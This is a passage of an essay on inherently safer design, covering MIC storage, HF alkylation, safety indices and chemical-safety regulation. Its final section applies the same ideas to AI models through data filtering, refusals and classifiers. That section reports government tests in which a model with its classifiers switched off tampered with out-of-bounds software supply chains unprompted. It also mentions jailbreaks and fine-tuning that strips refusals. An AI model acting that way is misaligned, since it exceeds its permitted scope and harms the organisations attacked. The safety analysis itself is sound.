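| Make MIC as a gas and use it at once | Little or no MIC in storage | Less pure product, pesticide units to redesign |
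| Rearrange the plant and store less | Smaller worst-case release | More starts and stops, or more MIC units |

The plant had already used the second option. Until 1978 it made carbaryl by combining naphthol with phosgene and then adding methylamine, with no MIC at any stage. That route corroded the equipment and produced a lot of waste, which new pollution laws were making expensive. Switching to MIC raised the yield from 86% to 92%. The switch increased the danger of a toxic cloud, but the committee thought it might well have reduced the total risk, depending on how much harm the pollution had been doing. Going back would not have removed every toxic gas, since the old route also used phosgene.

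Aldicarb, another of the plant's pesticides, is highly toxic if people swallow it, breathe it in or get it on their skin, so a factory in Georgia bound it to grains of gypsum. Impurities could spoil the coating, which made the grains clump and shed more toxic dust. A process without MIC would have protected the residents of Institute, but a less pure product would have exposed workers in Georgia, and probably farmhands, to more poison.

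DuPont used the third option at La Porte, Texas, where it consumed MIC moments after making it. The company had bought MIC from Institute until shipping restrictions after Bhopal forced a change. Its own process made MIC as a gas, with only a few pounds in the system at a time. The gas would not have been pure enough to make aldicarb at Institute, and purifying it would have meant collecting and storing some. Institute also made aldicarb in batches, which would have needed a small stock anyway.

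Between 1989 and 1991 Rhône-Poulenc considered a version of the fourth option, with a small MIC unit on each of the four pesticide lines. Each line would have held less MIC, but an accident could have happened in four places instead of one, and the company kept the single unit. Storing less in one place would have meant more shutdowns and start-ups, when accidents are most likely. The 2008 explosion happened during a start-up.

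The committee found that no option was best on every count. This is unsurprising, because a design that was best on safety, cost, purity and waste would probably have replaced the old one already. It would be more useful to know how the owners weighed the drawbacks of each option, but the records of this are poor, ranging from typed analyses to undated handwritten notes.

Bayer, the last owner, had identified 29 ways of making MIC and studied four of them in detail. One was a process it had run in Germany until 2002, which it rated best for waste, simplicity and how little material it recycled. That process depended on an ingredient that nobody sold in the United States, and the committee could not tell whether Bayer had considered making the ingredient itself. Bayer also compared whether each process would need new equipment, new research and a new approval from the EPA. All four alternatives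 needed all three, and the existing process needed none. A comparison that gives this much weight to those needs will nearly always favour the existing plant. Bayer's table left out the amount of MIC in storage and the chance of a release into the town.

The committee concluded that Bayer and the previous owners had mostly added protection to the existing process instead of changing it, and had never systematically looked for inherently safer alternatives. By the early 1990s, this protection included a double-walled underground tank, an emergency dump tank, a scrubber, a flare and leak alarms.

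#### How production ended

In August 2009, while its MIC unit was idle, Bayer announced a $25 million project it had planned after the 2008 explosion. The project included underground storage and a curtain of steam and ammonia to catch leaks, and it would have cut the maximum stock by 80%, to 40,000 pounds. According to the National Research Council, the company's headquarters chose that figure, apparently without working out whether 30,000 or 60,000 pounds would have better balanced the danger of storage against the danger of extra start-ups.

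In 2010 Bayer agreed with the EPA to withdraw aldicarb, and in January 2011 it said it would end MIC production by the middle of 2012. It still planned to restart the unit and run it until then. Local residents sued in February, a court issued a preliminary injunction, and on 18 March 2011 Bayer announced that it would not restart the unit.

MIC left Institute because Bayer stopped making the pesticides, which was not one of the four options. Ending production can also move the danger, since farmers may switch to other pesticides or lose more of their crops. The committee mentioned this possibility but did not try to estimate it.

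DuPont's neighbours at La Porte had accepted its MIC process, and the committee attributed this to the company's openness with them as well as the tiny quantity of MIC involved. But the plant was inherently safer only with respect to MIC. In November 2014, about 24,000 pounds of another toxic chemical, methyl mercaptan, escaped in the unit that made the same pesticide, and four workers died. The CSB investigated that accident too.

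### Hydrogen fluoride in refineries

Many refineries make alkylate, a high-octane ingredient of gasoline, by combining isobutane with other light hydrocarbons. The reaction needs a strong acid catalyst, traditionally either hydrogen fluoride (HF) or sulphuric acid. HF boils at about 20°C. It burns skin and lungs, and the fluoride it leaves in the body can stop the heart. When researchers released it in the Nevada desert in 1986, nearly all of it stayed in the air as a dense cloud instead of settling in a pool.

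On 21 June 2019 a pipe elbow ruptured in the HF alkylation unit at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery. According to the CSB's report, the elbow dated from about 1973 and its steel contained more nickel and copper than the neighbouring pipes, so the acid corroded it faster. Staff had measured the thickness of other pipes in the line but not that elbow, which had worn to about 0.012 inches. The escaping fluid, mostly propane with a few per cent of HF, caught fire, and a series of explosions threw a 38,000-pound piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River.

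The unit had two main defences against a cloud of acid. One was a system that drains the acid into a separate drum. An operator in the control room started it almost at once, and it moved more than 300,000 pounds of HF out of reach of the fire. The other was a set of water cannons to wash HF out of the air. The fire and explosions cut off their remote controls, and about 40 minutes passed before a worker in protective clothing switched on the pump by hand.

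The refinery estimated that 5,239 pounds of HF escaped. The water caught 1,968 pounds, and 3,271 pounds went into the air. Nobody died, and six people had minor injuries.

The draining system worked as designed, which is good evidence for added protection. But it had done its most important work before the fire could damage it, whereas the water cannons had to keep working during the accident they were meant to control. Philadelphia was also lucky in which pipe failed, because a rupture in a line carrying concentrated acid could have released far more acid before the unit drained. The owner announced within a week that it would close the refinery.

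#### Sulphuric acid and newer catalysts

Using sulphuric acid instead of HF removes the danger of a cloud that drifts for miles. Sulphuric acid burns anyone it touches, but it gives off almost no vapour at ordinary temperatures, so a spill stays close to the leak. However, a sulphuric acid unit typically uses around 15 pounds of acid for each barrel of alkylate, while an HF unit uses less than half a pound. A unit making 10,000 barrels a day needs about 68 tonnes of sulphuric acid daily, so three to four truckloads must be brought in and as many loads of used acid taken away. The same unit running on HF might need one truck every week or two.

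The used acid goes to a plant that burns it to sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas, and turns that back into fresh acid. A refinery can avoid the trucking by building such a plant on its own site, but its neighbours then live beside the sulphur dioxide. A truckload of HF is more dangerous than one of sulphuric acid, so counting trucks alone exaggerates how much danger has moved to the road. But people along the road still face a danger that hardly existed before, and probably nobody consulted them.

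Newer catalysts may avoid much of this trade-off. In 2021, Chevron converted the HF unit at its Salt Lake City refinery to an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid near room temperature and hardly evaporates. A refinery in Shandong, China, started a unit with a solid catalyst in 2015. Both kinds can be regenerated inside the unit, which keeps deliveries small. But solid catalysts clog quickly and need frequent cleaning with hydrogen, which is highly flammable. Few refineries have run either kind for long, so some of their weaknesses may still be unknown.

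Cost usually decides which acid a refiner uses. A refiner building a new unit can choose sulphuric acid at little extra cost. One that already has an HF unit would have to replace the reactors and add refrigeration to switch, which refiners estimate would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Scoring a design

Comparisons like these involve so many hazards that engineers have tried to reduce them to a single number. The oldest widely used method is Dow Chemical's Fire and Explosion Index. The engineer looks up a material factor between 1 and 40 for how readily the main material burns or reacts, then multiplies it by a process factor of up to 8, based on penalties for hazards such as heat-producing reactions, high pressure and large quantities. A material factor of 24 and a process factor of 4 give 96, the top of Dow's "moderate" band. Anything above 158 is "severe".

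The index covers only fire and explosion. Chlorine does not burn, so it gets the lowest material factor, 1, and a large chlorine store can look almost harmless. Dow has a separate index for toxic releases.

In 1993 Edwards and Lawrence, at Loughborough University, published a prototype index specifically for inherent safety. It gives points at each step of a chemical route for the quantity, flammability, explosiveness and toxicity of the materials, and for temperature, pressure and low yield. The points are added across all the steps, and a lower total is better. They tried it on six routes to methyl methacrylate, the raw material for acrylic glass. The most common route, which uses hydrogen cyanide, scored worst, and routes starting from tertiary butyl alcohol or isobutylene scored best. A chemist could calculate the index with very little information, before anyone had designed the plant.

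Anna-Mari Heikkilä extended the idea in Finland in 1999. Her index adds the heat of side reactions, corrosion, the type of equipment and the accident record of similar plants, and it scores each item on its worst value anywhere in the process. A process can score up to 6 points for toxicity, 5 for quantity, 4 for pressure and 2 for corrosion. These maximums act as weights, because they determine how far low pressure can make up for a toxic ingredient.

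#### A small comparison

Suppose an engineer scores two alkylation units from 0 (no hazard) to 4 (severe). The scores are illustrative.

| | HF | Sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud | 4 | 1 |
| Acid on the road | 1 | 3 |
| Used acid to process | 1 | 3 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **6** | **7** |
| **Total, toxic cloud counted twice** | **10** | **8** |

The HF unit looks safer if all the hazards are weighted equally, but the sulphuric acid unit looks safer if the toxic cloud is given more than one and a third times the weight of each of the others.

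Equal weights are no more neutral than any other choice. The second and third rows both follow from how much acid the unit uses, so the table arguably counts one drawback twice. If the engineer merges them into a single row, with scores of 1 and 3, HF totals 5 and sulphuric acid 4, which reverses the ranking even though the weights are still equal. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing how finely to divide the hazards.

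The National Research Council made a related complaint that the published indices seldom come with an explanation of where their weights come from. In its example, an owner would accept a small risk of a spill that harms the town to avoid a much larger risk of a fire that wrecks the plant. The neighbours might refuse that trade, and the employees, who want both their health and their jobs, might fall somewhere in between. A single index can't represent all three sets of priorities. The committee also found no agreement on which index to use, and very little use of any of them in industry.

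### Weights that people can see

The committee's proposed remedy was multi-attribute utility theory, a method from decision analysis that makes each group state its own weights. The group first agrees on the attributes that matter, such as cost or the size of the worst release. It scores each option on each attribute from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and it chooses weights that show how much it cares about the difference between worst and best. In the simplest version the weights add up to 1 and the total is

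*U* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + … + *k*ₙ*u*ₙ

where each *u* is a score and each *k* its weight. The option with the highest *U* is the one that group should prefer.

The method could have been applied to three of the choices at Institute. In this made-up example, the release score rises in proportion to the cut in stock. The owner gives weights of 0.2 to the worst release, 0.3 to purity and 0.5 to cost, while the neighbours give them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

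| Option | Worst release | Purity | Cost | Owner's total | Neighbours' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 200,000 pounds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Cut to 40,000 pounds | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Make MIC as a gas | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The two sides disagree about the best option, but both rank the smaller stock a close second, which a single index would not have shown. That makes the smaller stock an obvious place to start negotiating.

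The scores need not rise in proportion to the cut in stock. Forty thousand pounds is about 18 tonnes, nearly half the amount in the Bhopal tank, and the neighbours might feel that cutting the stock to that level removes only half of what worries them. Their score for the smaller stock would then drop from 0.8 to 0.5 and their total to 0.53, making the compromise much less attractive. The method at least shows that the disagreement is now about how dangerous 18 tonnes is.

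Working through the numbers can also surprise the people who supplied them. The committee describes a French car maker choosing between three body designs. One, made largely of plastic composite, was best or joint best on four of the five attributes, and the managers expected it to win. But a different design came first when the options were scored using the managers' own priorities, because they cared so much about the cost of producing each car. A Canadian power company that used the method found that its managers' answers implied a value of $2,500 for a hectare of lost wilderness, which people can now challenge if they think it too low.

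A company and its neighbours may weigh the same factors differently when comparing designs, for reasons that no calculation will remove. The National Research Council gives the example of an accident that would cost a firm $50 million and has a 3% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1.5 million a year, so a measure that halves the risk is worth up to $750,000 a year to the firm. The firm's expected loss includes harm to people outside the site only if they can make the firm pay for it.

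The Center for Chemical Process Safety recommended methods of this kind in 1995, but by 2012 chemical companies had hardly used them. Managers did not know the methods well, and some feared they were too crude or too expensive. The committee asked for a working group to adapt them to the industry. It also conceded that Bayer might have kept its existing process anyway, especially if it had used only its own weights.

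A scoring method can't account for a hazard that nobody has listed. A careful analyst comparing refrigerants in 1930 would have given CFCs the best safety scores for fire and poisoning, but would not have scored damage to the ozone layer.

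## Requiring inherently safer design by law

When Bayer compared ways of making MIC at Institute, no federal rule required it to look for a safer process or to explain why it had rejected one. Such rules can vary in strength. The weakest requires a company to consider alternatives. A stronger one requires it to record its reasons for rejecting them, so that an inspector can challenge those reasons. The strongest requires it to adopt an alternative wherever that is practicable. Regulators seldom name the process a company must use, because they would need to know the plant as well as its owner does.

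### Four working schemes

| Scheme | Consider alternatives | Give reasons for rejecting them | Adopt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, major-hazard sites | Regulator expects it | Yes, in the safety report that larger sites submit | Where reasonably practicable |
| New Jersey, since 2008 | Yes | Yes, to the state | No |
| Contra Costa County, California, since 1999 | Yes | Yes | Where feasible |
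| California refineries, since 2017 | Yes | Yes | Where feasible |

Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 do not separately require operators to choose an inherently safer design. Operators must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. HSE takes this to mean that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE expects operators to consider inherent safety first, but they can satisfy the duty with added protection. The operator has to show that its measures are sufficient, and the regulator can stop a site from operating if they are seriously deficient. An earlier version of these rules applied to the Buncefield depot when its tank overflowed.

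New Jersey passed its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act soon after Bhopal. Since 2008, each plant under the Act has had to review inherently safer technology, send the state a report and justify calling any option infeasible. The plant can take cost into account, and it does not have to install anything.

The Industrial Safety Ordinance of Contra Costa County, near San Francisco, requires refineries to adopt inherently safer systems as far as feasible and to document the basis for any refusal. The city of Richmond, in the county, has its own version, which covers Chevron's refinery. On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe at the refinery ruptured and the escaping vapour caught fire. All nineteen workers caught in the cloud survived, and about 15,000 local people sought medical treatment. Chevron's specialists had earlier advised inspecting pipes like this one more or switching to a steel that resists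 corrosion better. The ordinance applied mainly to new designs and to recommendations from hazard studies, so an ageing pipe in an old unit was easy to overlook.

The county tightened its ordinance after the fire, and in 2017 California adopted stricter rules for all its refineries. A refinery must now analyse its existing processes, look for ways to remove or reduce each serious hazard before turning to added protection, and carry out the most effective feasible measures.

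In all of these schemes, the company first judges what is feasible or practicable. The practical difference between them is how strongly an outsider can challenge that judgement.

### The federal rule

Congress gave the EPA power to regulate accidental chemical releases in 1990, and the agency's Risk Management Program dates from 1996. It applies to any facility that holds more than a set quantity of a listed substance, such as 1,000 pounds of hydrogen fluoride. The operator must analyse a worst-case release, run a prevention programme and file a plan. Program 3, the strictest of three levels, also requires a detailed study of each process's hazards.

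The EPA asked for comments on requiring inherently safer technology in 1995 but left it out of the original rules. In January 2017 it first required paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturers with Program 3 processes to analyse safer technology and document whether any inherently safer option was practicable, though they did not have to adopt one. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a law firm's history of the programme, gives compliance dates of 2021 and 2022 for the new provisions. The next administration delayed the whole rule, and a federal appeals court struck down the delay in 2018. The EPA rescinded the analysis requirement in December 2019, before any company had to comply with it.

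In March 2024 the EPA restored the duty for petroleum and chemical manufacturers and added a compulsory element for some of them. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) puts this smaller group at 662 facilities. It consists of refineries that use hydrogen fluoride to make alkylate, plants within a mile of another petroleum or chemical plant in the programme, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard study. These facilities had to assess whether inherently safer options were practicable and put at least one measure in place after each analysis. The measure did not have to be inherent, so even this rule, the strictest at the federal level, never required a company to remove a hazard. A company could instead use a passive measure such as a blast wall, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduced the risk as much.

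On 24 February 2026 the EPA proposed to drop all of this for existing plants. Only new Program 3 processes that start up at least three years after the final rule takes effect would need an analysis, whatever their industry. Their designers would consider inherent, passive, active and procedural measures in that order and record the result. Nobody would have to assess practicability or install anything. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) counts this as the fourth proposal to change the programme in ten years.

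The proposal is not yet law. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (7 August 2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year. Earthjustice, which campaigns against the change, still described it as a proposal on 24 September in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Until a final rule appears, the 2024 duties stand, with a deadline of 10 May 2027 (Mondaq). More than nine years after the first federal requirement, no deadline for complying with one has yet arrived.

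### Have the state and county rules worked?

The EPA has drawn three different conclusions from much the same evidence. In 2019 it found that accident rates in places that already had such rules were no lower than the national rate, and concluded that a national rule would probably not reduce accidents. In 2022 it withdrew that conclusion for New Jersey, because plants in the relevant industries there had only zero to two accidents a year. In 2026 it said that data from New Jersey and Contra Costa County were too limited to show whether the rules work, and treated the lack of evidence as a reason against a federal mandate.

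The 2022 position is the soundest on the statistics. Suppose New Jersey's plants would have had one accident a year without the law, and the law prevents three in every ten. The plants would then have about seven accidents in ten years instead of ten. A count of ten commonly varies by three in either direction by chance, so nobody could tell from it whether the law worked. The 2019 comparison also could not account for differences between the plants. New Jersey might have adopted its law because its plants were more dangerous or closer to houses, in which case an average accident rate could be a good result.

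Accident counts are also a poor measure of what these laws require. A better evaluation would compare how much hazardous material plants held before and after their reviews, and count how many plants changed a process as a result. The EPA's discussion contains no such figures for New Jersey or Contra Costa, and it does not use British or Californian refinery data. The agency now proposes to collect some of this information for new processes, including which safer designs companies considered, which they adopted and why they rejected the rest. Asking existing plants would have been more informative, because the disagreement is about them.

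### From 147 accidents to 81

The EPA's main statistical argument is that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, which it takes as a sign that many plants already had successful prevention programmes. The number of registered facilities fell too, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the rate went from 11.9 accidents per thousand facilities to 7.0, a drop of 41%. Chance would move counts of this size by only about ten, so the fall is probably real. (The EPA gives the same two totals once for all facilities and once for Program 3 facilities alone. Both can be right only if every accident in those years was at a Program 3 facility.)

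Accidents became less common while no federal duty to analyse safer technology was in force, so they can decline without one. Because the duty was not in force, the figures can't show whether it would have helped. Data that end in 2023 could hardly show that the 2024 requirements, which have a 2027 deadline, reduce accidents, yet EPA objects that recent data have not shown this.

Companies are responsible for reporting these accidents themselves, and not all of them do. One narrower rule the EPA has suggested would single out facilities that inspectors have caught failing to report. Plants also drop out of the figures when they cut their stock of a listed substance below the threshold. A waterworks that replaces chlorine with bleach can leave the programme, so part of the fall in registered facilities may come from inherently safer design. The EPA does not say how many left for that reason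 and how many closed.

#### Rare disasters

Most reportable accidents are small compared with Bhopal. Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 since 2004, with 113 deaths, so the typical accident killed nobody. A company can halve its number of leaks by fitting better pump seals and training its operators, without reducing the amount of chemical in its tanks. A fall in accidents therefore doesn't show that the worst possible accident has become smaller, because its size depends on how much the tanks hold.

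Statisticians have a simple rule for events that have not happened. If each facility has a small yearly chance *p* of a disaster, the chance of seeing none in *n* facility-years is about e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* = 3, so the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The programme's facilities ran for about 120,000 facility-years between 2014 and 2023, and none had an accident that killed a hundred members of the public. This record rules out a rate much above 3/120,000, or one in 40,000 per facility per year. A rate that high would be 25 times the one-in-a-million target that many protection studies use, and would mean a disaster about every three and a half years across 11,510 facilities. The true rate is probably far lower, but ten years of accident reports cannot establish that.

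The EPA applies the same reasoning to individual plants. The 662 facilities with the strictest duties had 184 accidents between 2019 and 2023. The agency calculates from this that 72% of them had no accident, and concludes that the duties would burden those plants without tangible benefit. The true share is higher, because some plants had more than one accident. But five years without an accident is weak evidence that a plant is safe from a disaster. Even the worst-maintained reactor in the worked example, which would burst on average once in 2,000 years, has a 99.75% chance of lasting five years without bursting.

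The same figures partly support the 2024 rule's choice of plants. The 662 facilities had 35 accidents in 2023, or 5.3 per hundred, against 0.7 per hundred for the programme as a whole. They made up under 6% of registered facilities but had 27% of the accidents that affected people or property off the site over the decade. Part of this gap arises because a recent accident was one way for a facility to qualify for the group. The EPA instead emphasises that most accidents with offsite effects happened at other facilities, but that would be true of almost any group this small.

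Hydrogen fluoride is a clearer example. Forty-three refineries in the programme use it to make alkylate, and their accidents over the decade cost an average of $31.8 million per refinery. Six of them accounted for 89% of the cost. EPA infers that most are managing the risk well, which may be right, especially if the same few refineries keep having accidents. But costs would also be this concentrated if all 43 ran a similar small risk of a very expensive accident and six were unlucky.

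### What the 2024 rule would have to achieve

The EPA estimates that putting in the compulsory measures would cost $168.7 million a year, about two-thirds of the cost of the whole 2024 rule. Adding the studies that the same plants must do first brings the figure to $208.9 million. Accidents at these plants cost an average of $277.6 million a year between 2014 and 2023. To pay for itself, the rule would have to prevent

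208.9 / 277.6 = 75%

of that damage. The EPA knows of no evidence that it would prevent even half, and nor does anyone else appear to have any.

The EPA's calculation leaves out harms it could not price, and its average comes from a decade without a catastrophe. If one of these plants had an accident as deadly as the first three days at Bhopal, about 2,500 people would die. At $12 million a death, roughly what US agencies use when they value lives saved, the loss would be $30 billion. If one such accident were expected every hundred years across all 662 plants, it would add $300 million to the average yearly damage, and the rule would need to prevent 36% of the total. If one were expected every thousand years, the rule would need to prevent 68%.

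So the verdict depends on how often a catastrophe would happen, which cannot be estimated from the accident record. The calculation also assumes that the measures reduce small and large accidents alike. Storing less toxic material would do little to prevent ordinary leaks but would greatly reduce the worst-case release, and a company could meet the 2024 rule with a different measure that barely reduced the risk of catastrophe. The case for the rule would be stronger if it required a measure that reduced the worst-case release.

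### The dispute over mandates

None of the schemes above requires the regulator to design a plant, and the 2024 rule left the choice of measure to the company. Opponents of a mandate object that a regulator cannot redesign a plant from outside, and the EPA now says that owners are in the best position to decide when a safer technology is appropriate. The objection is more serious when a company claims that nothing is practicable. Estimates the EPA has seen for converting or replacing a hydrogen fluoride unit range from $50 million to $900 million, and an inspector without access to the company's engineering studies would struggle to dispute a figure near the top of that range. Britain makes the operator prove its case, which helps only if the regulator employs people who can judge the proof.

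Existing plants also offer fewer options than new ones, according to the National Research Council's report on Institute, which the EPA cites. The agency still accepts that many inherently safer changes may be practicable after the design stage, as they were at Monthey and Blue Plains. A rule for new processes alone would take a long time to reach most of the hazard, because refineries can run for many decades (the elbow that failed in Philadelphia was about 46 years old). It may not change much in new plants either. Industry told the EPA in the 1990s that designers often analyzed inherently safer options already, and the agency expects that requiring a practicability study for new processes would add no burden, since companies are probably doing one anyway.

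A third complaint is that the analysis turns into paperwork. The Richmond fire gives this some support, since the refinery was operating under an ordinance on inherently safer systems and still had the wrong steel in an old pipe. EPA argues that a practicability study has no benefit unless the company then installs something. But the 2024 rule did require these plants to install something, and the studies look pointless mainly because EPA also proposes to remove that requirement.

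The EPA has a better argument about incentives. If a company must adopt whatever safer options it finds practicable, its engineers have a reason to find fewer, and they may avoid studying the expensive options that would do the most good. If the company only has to consider the options and explain its decisions, its engineers have less reason to leave any out, but the company can also ignore them. I expect publication to help, because a company has more to lose from a poor explanation if its neighbours can read it. But the 2026 proposal also reduces what companies must disclose to the public on request.

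Changing a process can also move a hazard or create a new one, and the EPA warns that a company may not notice this at the analysis stage. Every alternative therefore needs careful checking, but so do added protection and ordinary repairs, as Nypro's temporary pipe showed. The EPA adds that the safest option can depend on which cause of accident the company has in mind, which makes "practicable" hard to define. A rule could reduce this problem by naming the hazard. Companies in the programme already calculate a worst-case release, so the EPA could ask how much each alternative would reduce it. The regulator would have to ask separately about extra truck deliveries, which that calculation leaves out.

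Supporters of a mandate argue that a firm that does not pay for all the harm to its neighbours will put too little value on making the worst possible accident smaller. They also argue that firms seldom look for safer options, or act on them, without outside pressure, as the histories of Institute and Blue Plains suggest. A legal duty to analyse safer options directly addresses the failure to look for them, but it does much less about the first problem, because the company still decides how much weight to give its neighbours' harm when it judges what is practicable.

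The EPA's alternative is to focus on inspecting plants that have had accidents and, where their programmes are weak, use enforcement orders to require safer technology. This costs less, and the agency reasonably calls a past accident one of the best predictors of another. The approach would have led inspectors to Bhopal, which had a history of leaks, but it would miss a plant whose first serious accident is also its worst.

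The EPA has asked for comments on keeping compulsory measures for plants with "heightened risk". It suggests identifying these plants by unreported accidents, an accident that injured people off the site, several serious violations, or substantial property damage. The list covers only things that have already gone wrong, and leaves out the quantity of hazardous material on the site and the number of people it could reach.

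## Leaving a dangerous capability out of an AI model

A chemical plant contains a hazardous material because somebody ordered it, but a language model usually acquires a dangerous capability, meaning an ability to give substantial help with serious harm or to carry it out, without anybody asking for it. The model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network processes a very large collection of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Facts and skills improve these predictions, so training builds them into the weights. For example, a network that has learned some virology can better predict the next word of a virology paper, so it learns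 virology along with grammar, recipes and tax law. A shorter second stage teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pretraining gives models their capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that later training only brings them out in a usable form.

Researchers measure how badly a model predicts a kind of text by its loss:

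loss = the average of −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a 50% chance each time has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. Loss on virology papers is therefore a rough gauge of how much virology a model has learned, and many of the experiments below depend on it.

### Sorting AI measures by the plant categories

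*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies safety engineers' usual order of work to AI, starting with eliminating the hazard. If the hazard is the capability, the common AI measures fall into the categories used for chemical plants as follows.

| Measure | Category | What has to go right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not building the model | Inherent | Nothing |
| Filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data | Inherent | Nobody teaches the model the subject later |
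| Running the model on a computer with no outside connection | Passive | The isolation holds |
| Screening requests and answers with a classifier (a second, smaller model) | Active | The classifier spots the danger and blocks it |
| Limiting who may use the model | Procedural | Staff vet the users, and users keep their access to themselves |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Disputed | The model recognises a harmful request however the user words it |

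Refusal training is added protection by Hendershot's definitions because the hazard is still there, although a developer could call it inherent since it changes the model itself and adds no separate device. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, refusal training and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs but do not change the knowledge stored in the model. The model still has to detect each harmful request, much as a trip has to detect a high temperature, and users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past it.

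The safety of a strong vessel depends partly on how its steel ages. The safety of a model similarly depends partly on how it changes under fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest amount of new text. Fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's refusals, but it has to teach a capability the model never had.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and relies almost entirely on added measures to prevent its misuse for hacking. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The model still has the capability, but access rules (procedural), classifiers (active) and refusals restrict most users' access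 to it.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute give some idea of how a model behaves without its added safeguards. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model tampered with software that other organisations would install, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were out of bounds, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

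Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers can do much better with knowledge related to weapons. They argue that a model has that knowledge because its training data contained it, and that the data are too vast for anyone to design it out completely. Several groups have since measured how much of it a developer can leave out.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, worked on biology that could bear on weapons. They used a published set of proxy questions, which cover related facts that are fairly harmless in themselves. Their procedure had four steps:

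1. A large language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A plain text search let through every document that contained fewer than two of the terms, which was more than 90% of them.
3. A small classifier, which the team had trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and rejected those that scored above a threshold.
4. The team trained a model from scratch on what was left. The model went through some of the text twice, so that it processed as many tokens as an unfiltered twin.

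All this filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training needed. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the documents.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. On proxy questions without a list of possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions they scored lower than an otherwise identical unfiltered model, as intended, though some models that the team had treated after training scored even lower. The filtered models showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

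The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps a lot in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can run several thousand more for little extra money. They think good text on the subject is scarcer, because the proxy questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material should be harder to write. If they are right, the protection lasts as long as the expertise to write such text stays expensive. They also tried adding false information about the subject to the training text, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to correct.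 This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

One clear weakness of the filtered models was that they answered well when the team put a passage containing the answer before the question. They lacked the stored facts but could still read and reason about biology. A model probably adds little to the danger when it merely finds a passage that its user could have found with the same search tool. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even use this by leaving a subject out of the model and connecting the model to a database on that subject only for trusted users.

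#### How much a filter removes

Chen, Tucker and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They scored every document with a classifier, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data was filtered. On multiple-choice questions about weapons, where guessing gives 25%, filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Performance on general knowledge, computer code and prose did not drop significantly.

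Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which it had beaten chance. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses among the four. If it knows a fraction *k* of the answers, its score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75

On that assumption, the unfiltered model had learned 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model 7.7%, so filtering removed about a third of an already small amount of knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what was removed.

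Of the six types of classifier the researchers tried, a large model with written instructions was the most accurate on a set of artificial test documents. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had already flagged. With this check, filtering slightly raised the score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents, and that a few lines of instruction do not define harmful content precisely enough.

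Data filters that catch nearly all the dangerous text also discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of the relevant documents, 56 of every 100 documents it flags are false alarms.

#### Filtering words instead of documents

An otherwise harmless page can contain a dangerous sentence, and a model can learn from small amounts of text. GPT-2, an early language model that Radford helped train in 2019, picked up some basic French from a few stray phrases in English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens rather than whole pages. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

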